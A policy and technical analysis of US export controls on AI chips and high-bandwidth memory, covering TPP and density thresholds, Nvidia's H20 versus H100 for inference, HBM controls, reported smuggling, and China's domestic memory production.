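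This protection does not cover chips with a TPP below 1,600. A manufacturer using the H800's circuits could fit a TPP of about 1,580 on a die of 81 square millimeters. Ten of these chips would nearly match an H800's TPP without using more logic silicon, and none of them would be subject to 3A090. They could not share a circuit board, because BIS would then add their TPPs together. Each would need its own board and memory, and they would have to communicate over external links, but 3A090 set no limit on the speed of those links after October 2023. BIS seems to have relied on the cost and inconvenience of using so many small chips to deter this.

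CSET suggests another reason for measuring density. Officials probably wanted to lower the TPP limit to 1,600, but a limit that low would also have covered discontinued data center chips and gaming cards. Nvidia's V100, a data center chip from 2017, performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,000. Its 815-square-millimeter die gives it a density of only 2.45, which leaves it outside 3A090. Newer manufacturing processes fit more arithmetic into the same area, so density served as a rough test of how advanced a chip was.

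### What the density limit invites

The H20 shows the weakness of that test. Its performance density is close to the V100's, although Nvidia makes the H20 with a process several generations newer. The formula divides performance by the whole die area, including any part Nvidia has switched off. A manufacturer can therefore lower a modern chip's density to that of an old one by switching off part of it, without making the remaining circuits less advanced.

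Chipmakers routinely switch off parts of a die. Large dies often have defects, so designers include spare circuits and disable the faulty ones. The full H100 die has 18,432 cores for 32-bit arithmetic, but the products that Del Sozzo and colleagues examined use 16,896 or 14,592. A company that already sells partly disabled dies can make a slower version for export without designing a new die, though it loses some revenue if it could have sold the same die elsewhere as an H100.

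A better option for a manufacturer designing a new chip is to fill the extra area with something useful, such as a larger cache. The cache adds area without adding TPP, so it lowers the performance density. It can also make the chip faster in practice on work that spends much of its time waiting for memory, because data kept in the cache does not have to be fetched from outside memory again.

Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, searched for the best chip designs that comply with the US limits. Their optimized designs were 4 percent faster in prefill and 27 percent faster in decode than a baseline chip that the rules restrict. These designs are only on paper, and manufacturers may not find them worth building. But one would expect a larger gain in decode under a limit on arithmetic, because designers remain free to improve the memory that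 decode depends on.

Ning and Wentzlaff also tested whether other design features could improve the measure. Chips with the same theoretical arithmetic speed can differ widely in how fast they run a given task. Adding limits on suitable architectural features narrowed the range of results by a factor of up to 42.4. They propose using such features, rather than marketing, to distinguish gaming chips from data center chips. More limits would complicate a rule, though, and simplicity was one of BIS's reasons for the 2023 revision.

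### Does it make sense to weight by bit length?

A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,000, and so does a chip that performs 250 trillion 16-bit operations per second. BIS counts them as equally powerful, although the first performs four times as many operations.

There is a good engineering argument for weighting speed by bit length, because on many chips halving the bit length doubles the speed. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 624 trillion at 8 bits and 1,248 trillion at 4 bits, so its TPP is 4,992 in all three cases. A manufacturer therefore gains nothing by quoting a chip's speed for longer numbers, and a chip does not become more restricted merely because it can also handle shorter ones at proportionally higher speed.

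TPP is also much harder to exaggerate than advertised speeds. Del Sozzo and colleagues discuss Nvidia's claim that its chips became 1,000 times faster at AI work between 2016 and 2024, based on 19 trillion operations per second for the P100 and 20,000 trillion for the B200. But the P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers, while the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers and includes a doubling from skipping zeros. TPP excludes the doubling and adjusts for bit length, so it increases from 304 to 40,000, or about 130-fold.

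The usefulness of the shorter numbers depends on the model. If a model needs 16-bit arithmetic, the 4-bit chip is a poor substitute. Multiplying two 16-bit whole numbers takes 16 separate 4-bit multiplications, because each number consists of four 4-bit pieces and every piece of one must be multiplied by every piece of the other. With the same TPP as the 16-bit chip, the 4-bit chip performs only four times as many operations per second, so it would do this work at about a quarter of the speed.

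If the model works well with 4-bit arithmetic, the order reverses, and the 4-bit chip can be four times as fast as the 16-bit chip, at least where arithmetic is the bottleneck. This case has become more important since 2023. DeepSeek did most of V3's training multiplications with 8-bit numbers, and Nvidia's data center chips have supported 4-bit floating-point formats since 2024.

A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 could perform 150 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 300 trillion at 8 bits or 600 trillion at 4 bits. The H20 reaches 148 trillion at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8 bits, but has no faster mode for 4-bit floating-point numbers. A successor with such a mode could run suitable models twice as fast without a higher TPP.

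Many "4-bit" models use short numbers only for storage. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, store most of their parameters in a 4-bit format, but a chip without 4-bit arithmetic can convert them to longer numbers just before multiplying. Since exporters must use the bit length of the longer input, multiplying a 4-bit parameter by a 16-bit number counts as a 16-bit operation. The arithmetic is no faster, but the chip has far less data to read. In the first section's example, an A100 serving a single user with a 30-billion-parameter model had a ceiling of 33 tokens per second at 16 bits. At 4 bits, the parameters take up 15 gigabytes instead of 60, which raises the ceiling to about 133 tokens per second without changing the chip's TPP of 4,992.

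Weighting by bit length is probably still better than counting raw operations. A limit on raw operations would restrict a chip for supporting 4-bit numbers even if its owner could not use them, and manufacturers could easily comply by removing that mode. But TPP does not measure how much AI work a chip can do. As more models run at 8 or 4 bits, a fixed TPP limit permits more useful work than it did when 16 bits were normal.

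### Neither number includes memory

The TPP formula uses arithmetic speed and bit length. Performance density also takes into account the area of the logic dies. Neither metric includes memory capacity or memory bandwidth, so a manufacturer can add as much of each as it likes without bringing the chip closer to a limit.

Nvidia's H100 and H200 contain the same kind of logic die but differ in memory. The H100 has five stacks of HBM, while the H200 has six stacks of a more advanced type, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Memory bandwidth rises from 3.35 to 4.8 terabytes per second, and capacity from 80 to 141 gigabytes. The H200 is better at inference, but both chips have a TPP of about 15,800 and a performance density of 19.4.

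That omission mattered mainly for chips designed to be just under the limit, since the H100 and H200 were both far over it. The V100 and the H20 have similar TPPs and performance densities, but the V100 reads its memory at 0.9 terabytes per second and the H20 at 4.0. The H20's memory is also faster than the H100's, so it can beat the H100 in some inference work despite much slower arithmetic.

BIS knew that HBM was a sign of an AI chip. In the same rule, it told chip factories to be suspicious of orders from companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo if the product would contain HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. The factory should assume that such a product probably needs a license unless it can establish otherwise. BIS chose these criteria because a factory can easily check them. They helped identify chips that might exceed the arithmetic limits, but a chip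 with HBM and a low TPP was still outside 3A090.

The rule's stated purpose explains much of this. BIS wrote mainly about training large models, and its heading for the new parameters refers to chips "for AI training". A limit on arithmetic makes sense for training but much less sense for decode, where an H20 may be faster than an H100 despite having less than a sixth of its arithmetic throughput.

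### How well did the thresholds work?

The new limits clearly stopped lawful sales of the chips that had embarrassed BIS, but they came late. IFP's *The H20 Problem* notes that the H800 had been on the market for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s more than a year after the October 2023 rule appeared, so the chips that Chinese companies bought during those months remained useful long after the rule.

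The H20 was a large step down from the H800 for training. If peak arithmetic were the only constraint, a company would need about 13,700 H20s to train V3 as quickly as DeepSeek did with 2,048 H800s. The real number might be lower, because the H20 has faster links and memory and might spend less time waiting for data. Even so, buyers could not easily rewrite their software to recover the arithmetic performance that the 2023 limits took away. The link threshold's main failing was that buyers could make up for slower links this way.

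Del Sozzo and colleagues used data on 102 Nvidia data center chips to estimate the gap between the highest TPP available in the United States and the highest that Nvidia could export. The gap would have been 3.54-fold under the 2022 limits. It was 23.6-fold under the October 2023 limits, which the study lists as part of a January 2025 rule that kept them. The study compares the H20 with Nvidia's B300, a much newer chip.

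Most of that gap opened after BIS set the limits. When the H20 appeared, the H100 had 6.7 times its TPP. The rest of the gap came from Nvidia's progress between the H100 and the B300, while the limits stayed the same. A fixed threshold becomes more restrictive relative to the best chips every year.

The figure of 23.6 also depends on bit length, so the official measure overstates the gap between the B300 and the H20 for some models and understates it for others. The figure implies a TPP of about 56,000 for the B300. The chip reaches that only with 4-bit numbers, when it performs about 14,000 trillion operations per second. At 16 bits it performs around 2,250 trillion, about 15 times as many as the H20. For a model that can use 4-bit arithmetic, the B300 performs about 47 times as many operations per second as the H20, which has to do the same work with 8-bit numbers.

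The gap is smaller per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the B300 offers 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20. A Chinese company buying H20s would therefore pay about five times as much for the same peak arithmetic, rather than 24 times as much, before the extra costs of electricity and networking. The B300's memory bandwidth, 8 terabytes per second, is only about twice the H20's, so the H20 provides more than twice as much memory bandwidth per dollar at the study's prices.

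All these comparisons use theoretical peaks, and Del Sozzo and colleagues assume that the controls work as written, with no smuggling and no comparable chips from companies outside US jurisdiction. They also point out that the limits do not cover memory size or bandwidth, which matter a great deal for AI.

Smuggling did become a serious problem. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, judge that the October 2023 revision "appears to have successfully covered the relevant chips" and that widespread smuggling then replaced legal circumvention. They make the point in passing, to show that officials can define AI chips well enough for a control to work, and they rely on other people's reporting.

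People would hardly take the legal risk of smuggling H100s if the H20 were just as good for every purpose. The smuggling suggests that the limits blocked access to something valuable, most likely arithmetic performance for training. It also means that part of the remaining problem was enforcement, which a better choice of parameter could not solve.

But Nvidia continued to work around the rule legally, designing the H20, L20, L2 and RTX 4090D to stay within the new limits. Whether the rule covered "the relevant chips" depends on what the chips are for. It covered the best chips for training fairly well but left out the H20, which is very good for decode. In April 2025, the same month that Aarne and Petrie published their judgment, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license for the H20 as well.

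## December 2024: controls on high-bandwidth memory sold as a component

On December 2, 2024, BIS extended its chip controls to memory for the first time. The new control covers HBM sold as a separate component, which Chinese companies such as Huawei need to build their own AI chips. It does not cover memory already on finished AI chips, so Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China.

### How HBM works

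An ordinary memory chip sits on a circuit board some distance from the processor and exchanges data with it over a small number of wires. Even the fast memory chips on gaming cards have only 32 data connections each. HBM makers stack several layers of DRAM, often eight or twelve, and connect them with thousands of tiny vertical wires called through-silicon vias. The bottom layer is a logic die that passes data between the memory and the processor. A packaging company then places the stack right beside the processor on an interposer, a slice of silicon with very fine wiring.

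An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data connections, and each can carry 6.4 billion bits per second. The stack's bandwidth is therefore 1,024 × 6.4 ÷ 8, or 819 gigabytes per second. The newest memory chips for gaming cards run each connection about five times as fast, but each chip has only 32 connections, so its bandwidth is 128 gigabytes per second.

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make 97 percent of the world's HBM, according to AI Frontiers' commentary *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). The commentary also puts HBM at half the production cost of an AI chip.

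HBM and processors are made on different production lines, usually by different companies, and are combined only at the packaging stage. Until then, HBM can be exported separately. Nvidia's Chinese customers don't need to buy HBM stacks because the chips they buy already contain them, but Chinese chip designers such as Huawei do. BIS could therefore cut off Huawei's supply without changing what Nvidia could sell.

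### BIS's reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) gives an engineering reason and a strategic reason for controlling HBM. Faster processors need faster memory, which made HBM critical to both training and inference at scale. China's own AI chips also relied on imported HBM, so a control would "slow PRC attempts to indigenize advanced AI chip production".

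The control applies to Samsung and SK Hynix as well as Micron because the Korean companies make their HBM with American equipment, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

### Memory bandwidth density

BIS defined the controlled memory by a new measure:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack in square millimeters

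HBM falls under 3A090.c if its memory bandwidth density, which is bandwidth divided by area, is above 2 GB/s per square millimeter. If the stack is inside a package, exporters use the bandwidth and area of the package. The table applies the formula to typical products, using approximate areas.

| Memory | Bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Area (square millimeters) | Density | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
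| HBM3 stack | 819 | 110–120 | About 7 | Controlled |
| HBM2 stack | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | Controlled, but an exception may apply |
| GDDR7 chip (gaming cards) | 128 | 168 | 0.8 | Not controlled |
| DDR5 chip (ordinary computers) | 6.4 | 90 | 0.07 | Not controlled |

BIS divides bandwidth by area for much the same reason that it divides performance by area in performance density. If it had capped the bandwidth of each stack instead, chip designers could have used a larger number of smaller, slower stacks at little extra cost.

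The limit separates HBM from gaming memory well. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, every HBM stack then in production exceeded it, while the fastest gaming memory in the table reaches less than half of it. It is also hard to design around, because an HBM3 stack would have to lose about 70 percent of its bandwidth to comply, making it slower than the HBM2 stack in the table. The definition applies whether or not the memory follows the industry's HBM standards, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the control with a custom design.

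### Who can still buy HBM

Officials review license applications with a presumption of denial if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, and with a presumption of approval for other companies' operations in China.

BIS also created License Exception HBM, which lets suppliers from the United States and certain allied countries ship stacks with a density below 3.3 without a license. A typical HBM2 stack qualifies, but the fastest HBM2, at 307 gigabytes per second on the same area, has a density of 3.34 and does not. Officials told CSIS that they meant to keep HBM2 available under strict checks. The countrywide license requirement begins at a density of 2. CSIS puts it at 3.3, which is only the ceiling for the exception.

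The exception's conditions let suppliers keep track of the stacks. The company that designs the finished chip must buy the memory directly, not through a distributor, and the supplier must ship it straight to the packaging site. If a US or allied company runs the site, that company confirms in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the product to the designer. Any other site must return the finished chips to the supplier, which counts the stacks inside. If the count is off by more than 1 percent, the supplier must resolve the discrepancy before shipping more, or report it to BIS within 60 days. The finished chips generally must fall outside 3A090, so Huawei could not use the exception to build a chip above the arithmetic limits.

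### Why finished chips stayed legal

3A090.c does not cover a package that contains both HBM and logic if its "dominant function" is processing. A stack attached only to its own control die is still covered, because otherwise nearly all HBM would be exempt. The controls on finished AI chips depend only on TPP and performance density, and the Bureau of Industry and Security considered those controls sufficient.

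In early 2025, a Chinese company could not freely import a single HBM3 stack with a bandwidth of 819 gigabytes per second, but it could import H20s without a license, each with an HBM3 bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes per second. BIS's rules make sense as a way to hold back Chinese chip production, but little sense as a way to limit how fast China could run decode, the stage of inference that depends most on memory bandwidth. CSIS expected the control to help Nvidia in China, because its Chinese competitors would lose access to foreign HBM while the H20 could still ship with it.

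Other parts of the rule had the same aim. BIS restricted machines for etching through-silicon vias and changed its definition of advanced DRAM, which it uses to decide which Chinese memory factories face tighter limits on equipment. The old definition depended on the size of the circuit features, so a factory that stacked older DRAM into HBM could fall outside it. The new one covers DRAM with very small memory cells or with more than 0.288 gigabits of capacity per square millimeter. A 16-gigabyte HBM3 stack holds 128 gigabits on roughly 115 square millimeters, or about 1.1 gigabits per square millimeter, nearly four times the threshold.

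### January 2025: judging a chip by transistors and HBM

Chinese AI chips need processor dies as well as memory. Huawei had obtained many of its dies from Taiwan's TSMC, the leading foundry (a company that makes chips others design). According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, TSMC had produced 2.9 million dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. CSIS writes that shell companies had placed orders on Huawei's behalf.

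A foundry may not know it is making a restricted chip. TPP depends on the design and the performance the designer claims, and a dishonest customer can understate that performance. In its January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that contracts may forbid a foundry from analyzing the design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file even if the foundry can analyze it. Another company may also package several dies into a more powerful chip after they leave the foundry.

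Since 2023, BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. It now found that smaller chips could also exceed the 3A090 limits, so a customer could avoid suspicion by ordering a die with just under 50 billion transistors. BIS wanted criteria that manufacturers could check themselves. A foundry knows which production process it is using and can work out the transistor count with the packaging company.

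The new rule reversed the burden of proof. BIS presumes that a logic chip made with a process of about 16 nanometers or below is a data center chip under 3A090.a. A foundry or packaging company can overcome that presumption in these ways:

- The chip's designer is on BIS's approved list or meets the criteria for an authorized designer.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
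- A packaging company on BIS's approved list confirms the same count.

For chips without HBM, the ceiling rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

The transistor count is an estimate based on die area and the transistor density of the production process. Nvidia's H100 has about 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimeters. At the same density, 30 billion transistors would take up about 305 square millimeters. If such a die matched the H100's performance density, its TPP would be about 5,900, still above the 4,800 limit. At the old figure of 50 billion transistors, the TPP could have been about 9,900. A chip under the 30 billion threshold can therefore still need a license, but the foundry no longer has to presume that it does.

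The transistor count also covers products unrelated to data centers, such as Apple's largest laptop processors, which have more than 90 billion transistors and no HBM. BIS therefore needs its list of trusted designers to avoid disrupting ordinary trade. A packaging company can easily see whether a chip has HBM, but HBM became a less reliable sign of an AI chip in 2026, when manufacturers introduced inference chips without it.

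### The stockpile

Chinese companies had months of warning about the memory control. CSIS notes that Reuters reported the plan in July 2024 and that heavy buying had begun by early August. Even after BIS issued the rule, sellers had until December 31 to comply with its HBM provisions.

According to AI Frontiers, Huawei and Baidu stockpiled 6 million Samsung stacks before the announcement, and Chinese companies bought another 7 million in the last month. Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* cites SemiAnalysis's lower total of 11.4 million. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million chips and 11.4 million for about 1.4 million, before production losses.

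SemiAnalysis projected that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, as The Decoder reported. At that rate, the larger stockpile would last about two years if Huawei could use all of it. The control probably did little to reduce Huawei's output in 2025. A shorter delay would have made the control effective sooner, without any change to the parameter.

### How much does HBM limit Huawei?

By September 2025, HBM looked like a tighter limit than processor dies. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) called it "the bottleneck" in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. According to The Decoder's summary of their estimates, CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, might produce 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. In February 2026, AI Frontiers' best guess for Chinese production that year was 7 million stacks, enough for about 600,000 chips with eight stacks each if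 70 percent of the packaged chips worked.

Both forecasts now look too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of November 25, 2026. Huawei was shipping chips with its own brand of HBM, but it had not named the manufacturer, so it is unclear how much of that memory is Chinese.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, that figure would stay at about 1 percent through 2028, though the gap would narrow by 2030. Huawei trails partly because its processors are slower, with its best chip having roughly half the performance of an H100. But the difference between 4 percent and 1 percent suggests that most of Huawei's output still depends on foreign memory.

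Prices also point to a shortage. Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT card by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Its Chinese rival Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 percent. HBM was scarce worldwide, so the export control does not explain the whole increase. But Chinese buyers on the grey market were paying several times as much for HBM as buyers elsewhere, which is much harder to explain without the control.

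### Decoy processors and other gaps

Smugglers have exploited the exclusion for finished chips. In late 2024 and early 2025, Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove it. According to AI Frontiers, SemiAnalysis judged that this trade had stopped after seeing the companies' revenues return to normal.

Later reporting suggests that others took it up. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a report in the technology publication The Information about a chip design firm whose processors are too weak for any data center. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach HBM to these processors and ship the packages to Hong Kong under the processor's export code. Couriers carry them into mainland China, where workshops melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many stacks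 crack or warp in the process.

A broker in Shenzhen said that the price of one HBM3E unit, a faster version of HBM3, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. At that price, eight units would cost about $32,000, close to the price of a whole Ascend 950DT card, so Huawei can hardly be paying that much for most of its memory. The account relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the rules.

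The control arguably covers these packages already, because processing is not the dominant function of a package whose processor nobody will use. But BIS set no numerical test for "dominant function", which makes a decoy processor harder to identify. A memory bandwidth limit on finished chips, like the one the government applied by letter in April 2025, could narrow the gap if it covered every exporter.

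Chinese companies can also still buy much of the equipment they need to make HBM. BIS did not put CXMT on the Entity List, its list of foreign companies that need a license for many US goods. AI Frontiers attributes this to Japanese lobbying on behalf of the equipment maker Tokyo Electron. It also notes that Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell some older lithography machines, which print circuit patterns. According to AI Frontiers, the rule also left out equipment for hybrid bonding, a method of making thinner stacks. One analysis it cites found that CXMT probably had enough equipment for HBM production through 2026 or 2027.

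### CXMT's progress in 2026

CXMT began the year making HBM2, a generation that Korean companies introduced in 2016. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reported that CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026, but Mujtaba's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported a delay. In August, CXMT was making small quantities of the more advanced HBM3E, as The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported.

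At the end of October, CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20 to 30 percent of its HBM3E was usable, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E. Samsung was already selling the next generation, HBM4.

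Stacking makes low yields worse, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If a manufacturer adds eight layers and each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, only 66 percent of the stacks will work. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) puts CXMT's yields at about 30 percent for making the memory dies and 70 percent for the later steps. Multiplying the two gives 21 percent, close to the lower figure in the Reuters report.

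### Does the control speed up Chinese production or buy time?

Critics of export controls argue that they push Chinese companies to replace foreign suppliers, and CXMT's HBM3E is a good example. At a 20 percent yield, CXMT has to make five stacks to get one that works, while SK Hynix, at 70 percent, has to make about 1.4. If other costs were equal, each working stack would cost CXMT about 3.5 times as much as it costs SK Hynix. Few customers would choose a slower product at that price if they could buy from Korea. The control gives CXMT customers who have no better option, and their orders pay for the experience it needs to improve. Chinese equipment makers such as Naura are also developing tools to assemble HBM.

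Still, CXMT's effort began before the control. According to Reuters, CXMT was developing HBM3E as early as 2024, and CSIS reports that it was buying equipment for HBM by February of that year, ten months before the rule. American commentators had already suggested controlling HBM, so the threat of controls may have influenced CXMT, but China had been trying to make its own chips for decades. CXMT would probably have entered the HBM market anyway because it was profitable, though perhaps more slowly.

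The argument that the rule bought time is stronger, at least so far. Almost two years after the rule, China was not producing HBM in volume, and its leading memory maker was still at least a generation behind in commercial HBM. Stockpiled memory softened the effect for much of that period, and Huawei and its rivals felt the shortage most clearly in 2026. How much longer the shortage lasts depends largely on CXMT's yields and on whether CXMT can keep buying equipment. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, the supply of Chinese HBM will continue to severely limit Huawei through 2028.

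## 2024 to early 2025: the H20 and the shift toward inference

The H20 stayed within the 2023 limits on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density because it is relatively slow at arithmetic. In the March 2025 essay *Ban the H20*, Somala cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia produced more than a million H20s in 2024, and adds that most of them probably went to China. During the same period, AI companies began to release reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer and so spend much more time in decode, the stage that depends most on memory. Critics began to argue that a limit on arithmetic no longer restricted what mattered.

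### The H20 beside the H100

| Property | H20 | H100 | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 148 | 989 | 15% |
| 8-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 296 | 1,979 | 15% |
| Memory capacity (gigabytes) | 96 | 80 | 120% |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 3.35 | 119% |
| NVLink, both directions (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 900 | 100% |

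The H20 also costs much less than the H800, about 35 percent as much according to *StreamRL* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The H800 has the same arithmetic speed and memory as the H100.

Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, calculated that for 8-bit work the H20 needs about 74 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic circuits busy, and the H100 needs about 590. Below 74, memory bandwidth limits both chips, so the H20 is 19 percent faster. Its lead disappears at about 88 operations per byte, where the H100, still limited by its slower memory, matches the H20's peak arithmetic speed. Above 590, the H100 is 6.7 times as fast.

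### The claim that the H20 is 20 percent faster

The best-known claim about the H20 came from SemiAnalysis in November 2023, before mass production began. In *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) wrote that the H20 was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models. Somala made the narrower claim that the H20 has 20 percent more tokens per second at peak and 25 percent less delay between tokens, at low batch sizes. In April 2025, IFP cited SemiAnalysis for the broader claim that the H20 is 20 percent faster "at inference".

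The 20 percent figure depends heavily on batch size. It almost exactly matches the difference in memory bandwidth, so one would expect it only when memory bandwidth limits both chips.

### One model on both chips

A model with 70 billion parameters that uses all of them for every token needs about 140 billion operations per token. At 8 bits each, the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, which fits in either chip's memory.

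With one user and a short conversation, the chip reads all 70 gigabytes for each token. The H20's bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second allows about 57 tokens per second, and the H100's 3,350 allows about 48. The H20 spends only about half a millisecond of each token's 17.5 milliseconds on arithmetic, so its slow arithmetic hardly matters.

With more users, arithmetic becomes the limit, at a batch size of about 37 on the H20 and about 295 on the H100. Dividing each chip's peak operations per second by 140 billion operations per token gives a maximum of about 2,100 tokens per second on the H20 and 14,100 on the H100. The H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 users.

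Long conversations change the result again because of the key-value cache. For each earlier token, the model stores two lists of numbers, the keys and the values, in every layer. Its attention mechanism, which relates each new token to the earlier ones, has many parallel units called heads. In grouped attention, several heads share the same keys and values to save memory. A typical model of this size has 80 layers, each with eight groups, and each group stores 128 numbers per list. By the standard formula, which Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, also uses, that comes to:

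2 × 80 × 8 × 128 = 163,840 numbers, or about 160 kilobytes at 8 bits each

A conversation of 32,000 tokens therefore has a cache of about 5.2 gigabytes. Each user has a separate cache, so the caches account for nearly all the memory traffic in a very large batch. Memory bandwidth then limits the H20 to about 760 tokens per second and the H100 to about 640.

Attention to such a long conversation also adds about 84 billion operations per token if the model has 64 attention heads. Even so, the chips' arithmetic speed would allow about 1,300 tokens per second on the H20 and 8,800 on the H100. Memory bandwidth limits both chips to lower rates than these, so the H20 is again 19 percent faster. With very large batches, the two chips are about equally fast when conversations are 12,000 tokens long.

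### What the example leaves out

The large-batch figures don't account for memory capacity. Once the parameters are loaded, a single H100 has 10 gigabytes free, enough for one 32,000-token conversation, and a single H20 has 26, enough for four. At those batch sizes, the H20 could produce about 176 tokens per second in total and the H100 about 45, a gap that comes much more from the H20's extra 16 gigabytes of memory than from its extra bandwidth.

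Companies usually get around this by spreading a model over several chips. Eight H100s have room for 108 such conversations and eight H20s for 133. Bandwidth would then allow about 570 tokens per second per H100 and 690 per H20, or 22 percent more. These figures exclude the time the chips need to exchange data.

The example also assumes that the chips can use their full bandwidth. Chen tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with one user and found that an H100 reached only about 27 percent of its peak bandwidth in the main test. An L4, a small Nvidia chip with less than a tenth of the bandwidth, reached 81 percent. The gap arises partly because the host computer takes time to start each of the many small programs in a step, and a fast chip spends a larger share of its time waiting. When Chen recorded the whole sequence and replayed it with one command, the H100 ran 26 percent faster,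 though each step still took about three times the theoretical minimum.

Chen didn't test the H20, but this kind of delay would shrink its advantage over the H100, since extra bandwidth doesn't help while a chip waits for instructions. The advantage should shrink less with a 70-billion-parameter model, because the chip has more to read in each step.

### What shifts the balance between arithmetic and memory

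The length of the answer matters most for a single user. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model receives a 2,000-token prompt. If we ignore the cache, the H100 could process the prompt and write a 50-token answer in about 1.2 seconds, while the H20 would need about 1.8 because its prefill is slower. For a 10,000-token answer, which reasoning models often write, the H20 would need about 176 seconds and the H100 about 209. Long answers also enlarge the caches, which forces companies to use smaller batches, as Zhong and colleagues note. According to *BOOST* (2026), decode accounts for most of the delay in serving language models, increasingly so for reasoning models.

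Sparse models, such as mixtures of experts, also make arithmetic less important, at least at first. *MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that uses two of its eight experts for each token. At the A100's break-even batch size of about 156, each expert receives only 39 tokens on average. The chip still has to read all of each expert's parameters but does only a quarter of the usual arithmetic with them, so its arithmetic circuits run at no more than 25 percent of their peak in the expert layers. The effect is stronger in DeepSeek's models, which use a smaller share of their parameters for each token. Ignoring attention, Liu calculated that arithmetic becomes the H20's limit at a batch size of about 670 for such a model, rather than about 37.

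But a company with enough users can restore the larger batches by spreading the experts over many chips, as DeepSeek did with V3, so that each expert receives tokens from all the users at once. Sparse models therefore favor the H20 mainly at small and medium scale.

Compressed attention data has the opposite effect. DeepSeek's models store one compressed list per token and layer, shared by all the attention heads, instead of separate keys and values. This greatly reduces memory traffic but requires more arithmetic, because every head must process the whole compressed list. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable*, a paper from the Chinese AI company StepFun, compares attention's arithmetic and memory traffic across several models. The table uses its figures for a context of 32,000 tokens, with all numbers stored in 8 bits. The times are the minimum for each chip, calculated with the roofline formula.

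| Model | Data read per token (gigabytes) | Operations per token (billions) | Operations per byte | H20 (milliseconds) | H800 (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (compressed attention) | 1.15 | 589 | 512 | 2.0 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 235B (grouped attention) | 3.15 | 101 | 32 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

The H20 is faster than the H800 for Qwen3, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba, but the H800 is nearly six times as fast for DeepSeek-V3, because the work is far above the H20's break-even point of 74. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) finds that the H20 is the cheapest chip for decode with Qwen3, and the H800 is the cheapest with DeepSeek-V3. These costs are theoretical, but they complicate the case against the H20. Somala reports that Chinese orders for H20s jumped after DeepSeek released its models, but the attention in those models suits the H20 poorly. He acknowledges that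 compression makes arithmetic more important for short and medium contexts, but argues that long contexts are still limited by memory.

Finally, companies can run prefill and decode on separate machines, which lets them match a different chip to each stage's needs. A Chinese company with a few thousand H800s from 2023 could use them for prefill and buy H20s for decode. Zhu and colleagues at ByteDance and Peking University divided the work further, running attention on H20s and the experts on L40S chips, which have slower memory but cheaper arithmetic. They achieved up to 1.86 times the decode throughput of existing systems at the same cost.

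This weakens any limit that applies to one chip at a time. By itself, a chip with a serious weakness is a poor substitute for an H100, but it can be a good one if the buyer also has a chip without that weakness.

### How H20s perform in practice

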